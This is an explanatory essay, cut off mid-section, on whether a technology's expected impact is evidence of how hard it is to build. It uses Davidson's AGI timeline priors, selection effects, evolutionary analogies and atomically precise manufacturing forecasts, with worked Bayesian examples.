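# Whether a technology's expected impact is evidence about how hard it is to build

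## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Technology forecasters estimate whether people will build a technology, how much work it will take, and when they will finish. Direct evidence about an unbuilt technology is scarce, so forecasters look for indirect clues, such as how long similar projects took or how many people are working on the problem. One proposed clue is how much change the technology would bring. On this view, a technology that would transform work and wealth across the world is probably harder to build than a slightly better kettle.

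Tom Davidson believes that "a technology's impact is relevant to the likely difficulty of developing it." The sentence appears in a table in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), which estimates when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The estimate leaves aside everything known about how AI systems work and how good they had become. Davidson uses the claim to explain why the history of very large technological changes deserves some weight in the estimate.

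Just below this sentence, Davidson reports a cruder thought as a common objection to AGI, that "it would have such a large impact so is unrealistic." Davidson wanted to turn this objection into a number that a forecaster could use. The two statements differ in strength. The objection concludes from AGI's enormous effects that it is unrealistic, which could mean impossible, very hard, or merely far off. Davidson's sentence is only about difficulty, and it makes a claim of degree. Economic forecasts raise a similar suspicion. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, part of a blog series on the subject, asks whether growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy would be so abnormal that readers should doubt any argument predicting it.

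### Feasibility, difficulty, arrival and impact

Feasibility is whether anyone could build the technology at all, given enough time and effort. A perpetual motion machine, for example, is infeasible at any budget. Difficulty is how much research effort a feasible technology takes. Davidson's model separates the two by assigning some probability (10% in the central estimate) to AGI being impossible and spreading the rest over different amounts of effort. A forecaster can therefore be sure that AGI is possible but expect it to take centuries of work, or doubt that it is possible but expect it to take only a few decades if it is.

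When a technology arrives depends on how hard it is to build and how fast people put in the effort. The atomic bomb was hard to build, but it came early because the wartime United States put an enormous programme behind it. Davidson points out in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work, that physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and the bomb existed by 1945.

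Some invented figures make the mechanism plain. Suppose a technology takes 100,000 researcher-years, and the field starts with 1,000 researchers. If their number grows by 4% a year, which Davidson treats as typical of a research field, they finish in about 41 years. If it grows by 11%, Davidson's preferred figure for AI at the time, they finish in about 24. The difficulty is identical in both cases. (Real research is messier, since doubling the staff seldom doubles the progress.)

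High expected impact attracts money and researchers, so a technology that has it may arrive before an easier one with less expected impact. A fair test of whether expected impact is correlated with difficulty therefore has to measure the effort spent on each technology as well as its arrival date.

Davidson's model treats each year of serious work on AGI as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Its main measure of difficulty is the first-trial probability, the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first such year before counting any failures. This represents how easy AGI looked before work began. Because each trial is a year, the measure still depends partly on calendar time. Davidson handles this by first assuming an effort typical of a scientific field, then adjusting the forecast for the faster growth of AI research.

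Impact is how much a technology changes work, wealth or society once people use it. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that published Davidson's report when it was called Open Philanthropy, uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its benchmark for the largest impacts and calls a development on that scale transformative. Building a technology does not by itself produce its impact. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* notes large uncertainty about the gaps between creating a transformative system, deploying it and transforming society. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* mainly emphasizes the later stages, arguing that industries need many complementary innovations before a general-purpose system makes them more productive, and that these innovations spread only as fast as people and institutions can adopt them.

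A definition can make a technology's impact hard to separate from its difficulty. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects several definitions of "transformative AI", and most of them describe an effect. One requires a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, and another requires AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines the technology by its observed economic impact. Under that definition, slow adoption by hospitals or law firms makes transformative AI "hard to achieve", even if engineers finished building the software years ago. Impact and difficulty are then correlated partly because of the definition. Davidson's AGI is a better test case because its definition mentions only what the software can do and what it costs,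 so its impact has to be estimated separately.

That estimate is open to dispute. Severini (2025) argues that disagreement over whether AGI will transform society is largely philosophical, concerning the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. If so, two forecasters could share every technical belief about AGI and still expect very different effects from it. Davidson's claim would then have the slightly odd implication that, other things equal, the forecaster who expects AGI to change little should also think it somewhat easier to build.

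### What makes one fact evidence for another

A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The fact need not cause the hypothesis to be true, or prove it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a fact if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the fact leaves the odds of the hypothesis unchanged, so it isn't evidence for or against it.

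In a toy case from Davidson's report, a hidden coin toss decides how a red button behaves. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound; if tails, the chance is 1%. Someone presses the button and hears nothing. Before the press, the odds of tails to heads were 1 to 1. The chance of silence was 99% if the coin landed tails and 20% if it landed heads, so the likelihood ratio is 99/20, or 4.95. The odds of tails are now 4.95 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The chance that the next press makes a sound falls from 40.5% to about 14%.

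Now suppose the coin had been in plain view all along. The silent first press would then be no evidence about the second, because it mattered only as a clue to the coin. Statisticians say the coin screens off the first press from the second. Whether a fact counts as evidence therefore depends on what the person already knows.

The hypothesis is that a technology is hard to build, for example that it would take a typical research field more than a century. The evidence is that it would have a very large impact. The likelihood ratio compares how often hard technologies have impacts that large with how often easier ones do. If large impacts are twice as common among hard technologies, a forecaster who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or about a 67% probability that the technology is hard. Because the ratio compares groups, a single world-changing invention would not settle the claim,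 whether it was easy to build or took two hundred years.

### Priors, reference classes and base rates

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. A forecast about an unbuilt technology often depends mostly on the prior.

A sensible prior has to use some information about the goal. Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known attempt at a prior that assumes nothing, treats every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. Applied to AGI, with each year as a trial, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Davidson rejects this as absurd because the rule ignores so much information. It would give the same forecast for building AGI, building a ladder to the moon and touching a goat. The open question is whether a goal's expected impact is part of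 the information a prior should use.

Forecasters usually bring in such knowledge through a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to suggest a probability for it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs within the class. Davidson illustrates the step from base rate to difficulty with made-up data, supposing that researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. In the simple version of the model, a first-year probability of success of 1/m becomes 1/(m + N) after N failed years. The chance of 20 failures in a row is then (m − 1)/(m + 19), which equals 75% when m is 61. A forecaster who treated AGI as a typical such problem would start with a 1 in 61 chance of success in the first year.

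AGI belongs to many classes. Davidson uses four: ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build, other high-impact technologies that such fields are pursuing now, past developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanatory guide to the model, stresses that the choice among them makes a very large difference to the final forecast. Davidson gives most weight to the ambitious but feasible technologies, and calls the class of transformative developments only "somewhat informative", partly because it has so few members.

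The claim about impact is the reason for using that third class. A forecaster can calculate a base rate for any group of past events, even one made up of technologies whose names begin with A. The rate is useful only if the feature the group shares is related to how hard its members were to build.

### The two positions

Those who accept the claim hold that a forecaster who learns how large a technology's impact would be should revise the estimate of its difficulty. They can allow that the revision is modest and that other evidence may outweigh it. They can also point to a possible mechanism in The Gradient's essay, which argues that the hardest problems in AI limit how much it can transform, because people must still do the difficult parts of a job that a system fails at. If a technology must overcome the hardest parts of many tasks to have large effects, then large effects and great difficulty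 would tend to go together.

Defenders of the claim need evidence that high-impact technologies took more effort to build, on average, than lower-impact ones. They also need to show that the gap persists among technologies that a forecaster would otherwise have judged equally hard. The size of the gap matters too. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises a probability of 50% to about 52%, which hardly anyone would notice in a forecast, while a ratio of 5 raises it to 83%.

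Their opponents reply that the argument only repeats a doubt about feasibility that its users already had. Someone who finds it hard to believe that anybody could build AGI will therefore find its consequences hard to believe, and then cite those consequences as a new reason to doubt that it can be built. The opponents can draw some support from Davidson's model, in which decades of failure could not by themselves push the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. A lower figure required either evidence that the model leaves out or an expectation, formed before AI research began, that the work would take hundreds or thousands of years. The opponents ask what that expectation was based on, and suspect that it was a feeling about AGI presented as a judgment about its impact.

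In a more careful version of the reply, impact and difficulty may go together in the historical record, but impact is only a clue to what the engineers must do. A forecaster who has read the definition of AGI already knows that the software must handle nearly every cognitive task. That knowledge would screen off the impact, as the visible coin screened off the first press. On this account, The Gradient's mechanism is real but adds nothing to what the forecaster had already counted.

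The opponents also have a burden of proof. They must show that once a forecaster has a plain description of the technical task, the likelihood ratio for impact falls to 1, or so close to 1 that the difference would not matter. Showing that some people reason in a circle is not enough, because a sound argument can have careless users. The opponents' claim is a strong one to make about technologies nobody has built, whose technical demands forecasters may understand poorly.

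## Why valuable technologies that do not yet exist tend to be hard

Expected impact could be evidence of difficulty even if the two were unrelated across all technologies, built and unbuilt. When a technology is both valuable and easy, somebody usually builds it soon, so the valuable technologies that nobody has built yet are mostly hard. Similarly, a cheap flat on a good street that has been for sale for a year probably has something wrong with it.

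Value here means the benefit that potential builders expect, whether in money, military advantage or prestige. It is not quite the same as impact, but high expected impact counts as a sign of high value in this argument because somebody usually stands to gain a lot from a technology that would transform work and wealth.

### An invented example

The figures here are made up. Suppose people have thought of 1,000 technologies, 250 in each combination of high or low value and easy or hard. Half of the high-value ideas are hard, and so are half of the low-value ones, so at this stage a forecaster who hears that an idea is valuable learns nothing about its difficulty. Then builders get to work, and after some decades the list looks like this (the half-ideas come from applying percentages to 250):

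| Type of idea | Number at the start | Share built so far | Number still unbuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value, easy | 250 | 95% | 12.5 |
| High value, hard | 250 | 30% | 175 |
| Low value, easy | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Low value, hard | 250 | 5% | 237.5 |

Of the 187.5 high-value ideas still on the list, 175 (93%) are hard, compared with 237.5 of the 362.5 low-value ideas (66%).

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in two steps. First, learning that an idea is unbuilt raises the probability that it is hard from 50% to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Among unbuilt ideas, 42% of the hard ones are valuable but only 9% of the easy ones are, a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. Learning that the idea is valuable then raises the odds to 14 to 1, or 93%.

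Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Suppose gallstones and diabetes are unrelated in the general population, and either can put a person in hospital. A patient without gallstones must be there for some other reason, and so is more likely than the average person to have diabetes. Among patients, the two diseases are therefore negatively correlated, even though neither affects the other. Looking only at technologies that haven't been built has a similar effect to looking only at hospital patients. A technology may not exist yet because few people wanted it or because it is hard to build. If many people wanted it, lack of demand can't explain its absence, and difficulty becomes the more likely explanation.

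Among the technologies that do exist in this example, the valuable ones are also more often hard. Builders have finished 312.5 high-value ideas, of which 24% were hard, and 137.5 low-value ideas, of which only 9% were hard, because few people spend decades on an idea of little value. A historian who compared great inventions with small ones would find that the great ones took more work on average, even though value and difficulty were unrelated in the full list of 1,000. A correlation in the historical record is therefore not enough to show that large impact itself makes a technology hard.

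Selection also makes unbuilt high-value ideas more likely to be impossible than unbuilt low-value ones. If we add 200 impossible ideas to the example, half of them high in value, they all stay unbuilt and make up 35% of the unbuilt high-value ideas, compared with 22% of the unbuilt low-value ones. This gives some support to the cruder objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But the size of the consequences matters only because it led people who badly wanted AGI to look for a way to build it, and their failure is the evidence.

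### When the effect weakens or disappears

Now suppose that every idea on the original list needed a component that did not exist until last year, such as a cheap enough chip. Nobody could have tried any of them before then, so all 1,000 are still unbuilt. Exactly half of the high-value ideas are hard, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A forecaster would be mistaken to infer difficulty from impact in this case.

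A much smaller disturbance also weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose the missing component held back only a tenth of the ideas, spread evenly over the four types, and the forecaster can't tell which ones. The likelihood ratio then drops from 4.7 to 2.1, or to 1.1 if the component held back half of the ideas. The original ratio was high because only 12.5 of the 250 valuable, easy ideas were left, so adding even a few that had been held back lowers it sharply.

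| Change to the invented example | Hard share of unbuilt high-value ideas | Hard share of unbuilt low-value ideas | Likelihood ratio for high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 66% | 4.7 |
| Missing component held back a tenth of ideas until last year | 83% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Missing component held back half of ideas until last year | 62% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Missing component held back all ideas until last year | 50% | 50% | 1 |
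| Builders foresaw the value of only half the high-value ideas | 75% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Builders finished 90.5% of hard, high-value ideas | 66% | 66% | 1 |

It is fair to call a technology with a missing prerequisite hard if its builders have to supply the prerequisite themselves. But other people often develop the prerequisite for their own purposes, and the work that remains may be modest. A forecaster who wants to know when the technology will arrive cares about that remaining work.

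Once the component exists, builders start finishing the easy ideas faster than the hard ones. Suppose half of the high-value ideas are hard, and each year builders finish 20% of the remaining easy ones and 2% of the remaining hard ones. The hard share of unbuilt ideas rises from 50% to 73% after five years and to 88% after ten. A technology's absence is therefore weak evidence of difficulty in the first year and fairly strong evidence a decade later, so the forecaster needs to know when serious attempts became possible.

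For AGI, the date from which to start counting failures is open to argument. Davidson chooses a start date such that earlier failures are very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The main choice is 1956, the conventional beginning of AI as a field. One alternative starts the count when people could first afford the computation needed to run a human brain. In the overall forecast, the central estimate gives a 15% weight to a start in 2000, while the high-end estimate gives it 80%. Someone who prefers the later date should learn much less from the fact that something so valuable did not exist by 2020, because on that view most of the earlier researchers had no real chance of building it.

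Builders also act on the value they expect, which may be far below the real value. If they had recognised only half of the high-value ideas and treated the rest as low-value, the likelihood ratio would be 1.3. If they had recognised none, it would be 1. What counts is therefore the impact that earlier builders expected, and a forecaster's own estimate today is only a rough guide to that. AGI does reasonably well on this test because AI researchers have had it as a central aim since the 1950s. (Having a goal is not the same as foreseeing what it would do to the world economy, of course.)

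Builders have little incentive to pursue value they cannot capture, much as they have little incentive to pursue value they cannot see. If a company proved that an old, unpatented pill treats a second disease, it couldn't stop its competitors from selling the pill. The company may therefore never run the trial, however many patients would benefit.

The same problem weakens the argument for technologies with the largest impact. A firm that expects to earn a hundred billion dollars from a product already has ample reason to pursue it. If the product would also transform society, most of the additional benefit would go to other people, so the firm may not try any harder. Governments and charities sometimes fund work with wide benefits, which partly offsets this. Still, selection is stronger evidence that lucrative unbuilt technologies are hard than that transformative ones are even harder. Forecasters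 who cite AGI's impact usually mean its transformative effects.

Some valuable problems also attract hardly any attention. Researchers choose problems according to funding, training and fashion, and a problem that falls between two disciplines can be neglected for a long time. If only five people have worked on an idea for two years, their failure to build it is weak evidence that it is hard, however valuable it would be.

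The last row of the table has a less obvious cause. In the original example, high value cuts the unbuilt share of easy ideas tenfold, from 50% to 5%, but that of hard ideas only from 95% to 70%. High value is evidence of difficulty only because of that difference. If governments spent so much on hard, valuable projects that builders finished 90.5% of them, high value would cut both shares tenfold and would no longer be evidence of difficulty. This seems unlikely in general, since the same amount of money is normally enough to finish more easy projects than hard ones, but it could happen in fields where funders deliberately seek out the hardest problems.

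These exceptions weaken only the argument from selection. The Gradient's argument that AI's hardest problems limit its impact would still apply to a technology that nobody could attempt before last year. The essay also suggests that real-world impact may depend on tasks nobody has yet identified. If so, forecasters who work from a fixed list of tasks will tend to underestimate the work required.

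### The evolutionary optimality challenge

A similar argument appears in the debate over human enhancement, meaning attempts to improve healthy people's bodies or minds with drugs, genetic changes or devices. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking of any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Natural selection has acted on variations in the human body for a very long time, so a simple change that would have helped people survive and reproduce should already be common. A pill that improves memory with no drawbacks is therefore suspicious in the same way as an easy, valuable technology that nobody has built.

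In biology, the suspicion is mainly that an apparent improvement has hidden harms. For example, geneticists engineered mice with better memories, but the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) divide the good answers to why evolution has not already made a beneficial change into three groups. One is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A large head at birth was also dangerous before caesarean sections. A treatment that made the brain grow a little more before birth might have harmed hunter-gatherers but could help people now. The case for sleeping less is weaker, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy.

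Another possible answer is that evolution could not produce the trait, or has not had time. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton. The appendix may persist because a smaller one is more prone to infection, so evolution cannot safely remove it in small steps. Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35% of adults have it.

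The remaining group covers traits that people want but that do not help them reproduce. Contraceptives are the clearest case. They let people turn off their fertility at will, an ability that evolution would not favor because it tends to reduce reproduction.

These answers closely match the exceptions for technologies. A new demand or a newly cheap resource can make an old idea worthwhile, and builders may have lacked a tool or had too little time. Reproductive success differs from human welfare much as an inventor's profit differs from the public benefit.

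Bostrom and colleagues add that evolution's inability to use one method does not explain why a trait is missing if evolution could have produced the trait another way. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks a technology does not exist yet because one of its components was only recently invented should check whether builders could have managed without that component.

A good answer to the challenge removes one reason for doubt, but it does not make the enhancement easy. Bostrom and colleagues think that changing people's appetites meets the challenge, because a craving for calories was useful when food was scarce but now causes obesity. They also acknowledged in 2021 that considerable investment had brought only limited success. Drugs that reduce appetite have since come into wide use. Their chapter explains the method through examples and does not count how often it gives the right answer, so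 it provides a well-developed parallel to the selection argument but not a measured likelihood ratio.

Errors also have different consequences in safety checks and in forecasts. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan had criticised the approach for assuming that evolution produces optimal results. Bostrom and colleagues reply that anyone who overrates evolution will merely raise too many false alarms, and that an enhancement which passes even this severe test deserves more confidence. That is a reasonable defence of a safety check, but it does not carry over to forecasting, where someone who overrates how thoroughly people have searched will expect valuable technologies to be harder than they are.

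### Crowded fields

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, debated how suddenly AI would advance, and one point at issue was how thoroughly people search. Christiano argued that many people will work on something obviously very valuable and try many approaches, so most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of spending and a lot at stake. A new approach usually starts out worse than the established one. In a small field, nobody may pay attention until the new approach is better, but in a large field people tend to notice and invest well before that.

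Christiano's conclusion is about the pace of progress, not the total work required. A crowded field can advance smoothly and still reach its goal within ten years. But the conclusion is still relevant to selection, because if crowded fields regularly missed easy routes to valuable goals, someone would occasionally find one and performance would jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare on natural and desirable measures. That suggests few easy routes stay hidden where people have something to measure and reason to care about it. This evidence is less helpful for a technology with no predecessor.

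Yudkowsky pointed to startups, which sometimes build something valuable that large companies failed to build despite having the money, staff and incentive. Christiano answered that startups that make rapid and unpredictable technical progress account for a very small share of the total.

The selection argument has little force in an uncrowded field, so it depends on how broadly one defines the field. A successful startup's field looks uncrowded if it includes only the startup's particular problem, which nobody else had tackled. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but many more had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. AI as a whole is crowded today, but the particular method that first produces AGI might not be, in which case the argument would have little force for that method.

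Another participant in the discussion suggested looking at the returns on all startups, including the failures. In their hypothetical example, if startups together earned 100% while the rest of the economy earned 5%, many valuable and easy ideas would have to be available. If startups earned 10%, the difference could be ordinary compensation for risk. The test is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to decide which field a company belongs to, but it misses benefits that startups create and cannot charge for.

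Yudkowsky also argued from criticality, the threshold at which a nuclear chain reaction begins to sustain itself. Adding material changes little below this threshold, but even a small addition has enormous effects just above it. If a technology has such a threshold, its final step can have a huge impact without taking much work. Christiano agreed there were excellent reasons to treat nuclear weapons as an exception to gradual progress, but thought the debate had produced few comparable arguments about AI.

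### Davidson's reasons for the link

The selection argument fits awkwardly into Davidson's model, because the model sets the first-trial probability before counting any failures. At the central setting, the 64 failed years from 1956 then lower the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The selection argument relies on the same failures, because its evidence is that people wanted AGI and tried to build it, but it still did not exist. A forecaster who lowered the first-trial probability for that reason and then counted the failed years would be using the same evidence twice. Selection could properly lower the first-trial probability only through attempts made before 1956, when the available computers were very limited.

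Davidson's report gives a different argument, based on the rarity of transformative change. AGI would be one of several possible transformative developments, so the chance that it arrives in a given year can't exceed the chance that some transformative development arrives that year. If such developments are rare, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year. No comparable limit applies to better kettles, because new ones appear all the time. AGI's expected impact matters here because it puts AGI in a category of rare events.

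Davidson makes a related argument about technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. Suppose ten of them were transformative. If each had a good chance of success, a forecaster would have to expect several transformations within a decade, which seems far too many. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to succeed in that time, which limits the first-trial probability to at most 1 in 100. If the expected number is below 0.25, the limit falls to 1 in 300. Davidson gives the exact figures very little weight, and someone who thinks the coming decade will be unusual can reject the expectation on which the calculation is based.

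Even if the argument is correct, its effect is limited. Davidson's optimistic reading of the record of ambitious research fields suggests a first-trial probability of 1 in 50, which implies a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as one trial. Capping the first-trial probability at 1 in 100 lowers that chance to about 9%. A ceiling of 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 makes no difference to a forecaster who already uses Davidson's central figure of 1 in 300.

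## Whether the argument only restates doubts about feasibility

Someone who calls AGI unrealistic because it would change too much may never have thought about selection, or about how rare transformations are. Opponents who reply that this only restates a doubt about feasibility may mean that the reasoning is circular, that it counts the same failures twice, or that it mistakes a forecast with many conditions for a technology that is hard to build.

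### Circular reasoning

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that researchers will build AGI this century, and a 90% chance that AGI would transform the economy if they did. If nothing else could transform the economy that much, the chance of a transformation is 5% × 90%, or 4.5%. The forecaster then argues that AGI is unlikely because such a transformation is very unlikely. This argument is circular, because the forecaster used the 5% to calculate the 4.5%.

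The same inference is sound if the low figure comes from something other than doubts about feasibility. An economist who has studied growth records and has no opinion about AI might put the chance of a transformed economy this century at no more than 10%. If AGI would cause such a transformation 90% of the time, the chance of AGI this century can't exceed 10%/90%, or about 11%. If AGI would do so half the time, the ceiling rises to 20%. A quick check for circularity is to ask whether someone with no view on the engineering could have reached the low figure, as the economist could but the first forecaster could not.

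Even the economist's ceiling applies only to AGI arriving by a certain date, which depends on effort as well as difficulty. Linking impact to difficulty requires different evidence, such as a record of past technologies in which some people rated the effects and others independently measured the work, or a mechanism that makes larger effects require more engineering. The tendency of builders to finish valuable, easy ideas early would also qualify.

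Davidson responds to a related worry, that the model would give too much probability to wild events such as somebody finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson gives several reasons for a lower estimate in such cases. No serious scientific field has the philosopher's stone as a central aim, and people tried for a very long time to turn lead into gold. Most experts think AGI is possible, and humans are an existing example of general intelligence, whereas there is no existing example of an elixir of life. The number of AI researchers is also growing quickly, while many of the wilder goals attract less effort than they once did. These reasons are independent of impact, because someone could use all of them without considering how the technology would change the world.

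### Counting the same evidence twice

High expected impact attracts effort, and failure despite a lot of effort is evidence of difficulty. If that is the only connection between expected impact and difficulty, a forecaster who already knows how much effort has failed learns nothing more about difficulty from the expected impact.

Some invented figures show the size of the mistake. Suppose half of all ideas are easy and half are hard, regardless of their value. Every 1,000 researcher-years has a 10% chance of finishing an easy idea and a 1% chance of finishing a hard one. High-value ideas attract 20,000 researcher-years and low-value ideas attract 2,000. An easy, high-value idea then has a 12% chance of remaining unbuilt (0.9 to the power of 20), compared with 82% for a hard one.

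| What the forecaster knows about an unbuilt idea | Odds of hard to easy | Probability that it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Low value, effort unknown | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| High value, effort unknown | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| 20,000 researcher-years have failed, value unknown | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| Both high value and the failed effort, counted correctly | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| Both, counted as if they were separate evidence | 23 to 1 | 96% |

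Someone who doesn't know how much effort an idea would take can learn a lot about that from its value. Among unbuilt ideas, 45% of the hard ones are high in value but only 13% of the easy ones are, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The last row multiplies the correct odds by that ratio a second time.

People can make this mistake without noticing, because initial doubt and doubt learned from failure can look the same. Davidson describes two observers, one who starts with a 1 in 10 chance of success per trial and sees ten failures, and another who starts at 1 in 20 and sees none. Both now give the next trial a 1 in 20 chance, and ten more failures would lower both estimates to 1 in 30. Someone who borrows a low estimate from a colleague should therefore check whether the colleague has already accounted for the failures.

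Past effort can make a technology's expected impact redundant as evidence of difficulty only if the forecaster knows how much effort there has been. Companies don't usually announce the projects they abandon, so high expected value may be evidence of unreported attempts. High value may also attract abler researchers, whose failure is stronger evidence of difficulty than a weaker team's failure over the same number of years. And if larger effects require more engineering, expected impact remains informative even when the record of effort is perfect.

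In that last case, a full technical description of the task could still screen off the impact, but only for people who understand it. If a forecaster can't follow either of two chemical proposals, but chemists expect one of them to cut the price of nearly every manufactured product, that expectation is a useful hint about how much the process has to do. A chemist who has read and understood both proposals doesn't need the hint. The opponents' strongest claim is that the likelihood ratio is always 1 once a description is available. This is hard to accept, because the ratio may be 1 for a specialist and well above 1 for everybody else.

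### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would use tiny machines to build products from molecules, placing each atom where the design requires it. The engineer Eric Drexler originated the idea and described it in books such as *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Its effects could be enormous. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, lists cheap energy, carbon capture, cell-sized medical devices and manufacturing from almost any raw material. It also warns that wide access to the technology could let many people make weapons as destructive as nuclear ones.

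In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, estimated how likely it is that different versions of the technology are possible in principle, regardless of whether they would be economically viable to develop. Snodin called these estimates rough and unstable, but they are useful here because the versions differ in how much they would change the world.

| Version | What it requires | Chance that it is feasible |
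|---|---|---|
| Core | Nanoscale machines that mechanically join small molecules into useful, atomically precise products | Already exists in nature |
| Complex | Intricate, very stiff machines that work quickly in a vacuum and pass parts to progressively larger assemblers | 50% |
| Consequential | A complex system that makes many high-performance products for at most $1,000 a kilogram, and produces its own weight in three days or less | 5–25% |
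| Advanced nanotechnology | Any nanoscale technology that roughly matches or exceeds the manufacturing abilities of the consequential version | 20–70% |

The core version already exists in every living cell, because ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins, are atomically precise machines with atomically precise products. The complex version has no such natural example, and Snodin wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that it was impossible, perhaps because atoms come in too few sizes to make suitable parts. Snodin gave a 10–50% chance that the consequential version is feasible if the complex one is. If the complex version has a 50% chance of being feasible, the consequential version's overall chance is 5–25%.

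Some of this fall follows from logic. Every consequential system is also a complex system, so a consequential system can't be more probable than a complex one. It also can't take less work than the easiest complex system, because anyone who built it would have built a complex system. When definitions are nested like this, the one that requires more impact is never easier to meet.

But logic does not determine how far the probability falls. Requiring the machine to be green would also lower it, but by almost nothing. Snodin's large reduction came from engineering doubts. The system might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain, or no design might exploit the favourable physics. Someone who had those doubts and then lowered the probability further because the consequences were large would be counting the doubts twice.

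The table's last row counts even more against the claim about impact. Advanced nanotechnology is at least as powerful as the consequential version, yet Snodin considered it about three times as likely to be feasible, because its definition specifies the machine less strictly and so allows many more ways of reaching the same result.

A definition based on large effects can be easy to satisfy if any one of several effects is enough. 80,000 Hours is confident that people can create simple atomically precise manufacturing but unsure that they can make it good enough to provide every benefit it lists. It adds that any one of these benefits would give people a strong incentive to develop the technology. If four benefits each had an independent 20% chance (an invented figure), the chance of getting all four would be 0.16%, but the chance of getting at least one would be 59%. Similarly, a note in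 Cold Takes points out that transformative AI could be more probable than AGI, because systems that automated scientific research might transform the world without being able to do everything else.

The logic of added conditions is also limited to cases where one technology must meet all the requirements of another and more. AGI and a kettle aren't related in that way, so comparing how hard they are to build requires evidence beyond their definitions.

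### Slow progress and missed forecasts in nanotechnology

Snodin guessed that in 35 years researchers had made perhaps 10% of the progress needed for atomically precise manufacturing. IBM demonstrated in 1989 that a scanning probe microscope could move individual atoms, and the technique did not seem to have improved much by 2022. The first step on another route may be to use large protein structures to hold molecules in place for assembly. Protein engineering had advanced considerably, but nobody had yet shown that this step was possible.

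At that pace, the remaining 90% would take another 315 years. Yet Snodin's median arrival date was about 2110, assuming the broader advanced nanotechnology is feasible. If the same 10% applies to that broader technology, progress would have to average about three and a half times its earlier pace to meet that date. Snodin thought a dedicated research field might emerge and that AI was already improving models of proteins. The economist Robin Hanson had guessed in 2013 that something similar would take roughly 100 to 300 years.

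Snodin estimated that well-directed funding came to only $10–100 million a year, and had the impression that most researchers in the relevant fields had never heard of the idea. The first few steps also had little commercial use, however valuable the last ones might be. The slow progress is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks. A forecaster who knew only the expected impact might miss this and assume that thousands of people had spent those 35 years trying and failing. Snodin still expected an enormous engineering challenge, based on an examination of the proposed steps.

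Snodin estimated a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. The chance that it would arrive by then after transformative AI was 16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (advanced nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (people then develop it in time), or about 3%, which brought the total to 4–5%. One critic found this astonishingly high and put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The critic argued that a small number of researchers would need several breakthroughs in a row, that there was no profit motive or arms race to fund them, and that simulations were too slow and inaccurate to replace much of the laboratory work. The critic was hundreds of times more pessimistic than Snodin, yet none of these reasons depended on the technology's impact, except perhaps the one about funding.

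Earlier enthusiasts did much worse. Yudkowsky, then about 20 years old, predicted that nanotechnology of Drexler's kind would arrive by 2010. Others in the 1990s and 2000s feared "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating machines that turns everything into copies of itself. Neither happened. Lowering the odds of high-impact technologies would have improved these forecasts, but so would looking carefully at how far ribosomes are from a factory that can make a laptop. Since either method would have helped, the case can't show that impact was the better guide.

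### Bottlenecks and transformative AI

In their essay in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang give a reason for the link that doesn't start from doubts about feasibility. They draw on the economist William Baumol, who noted in the 1960s that the sectors that improve least can hold back a whole economy's growth. In their example, an economy produces only opinion articles and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, and the economy merely doubles.

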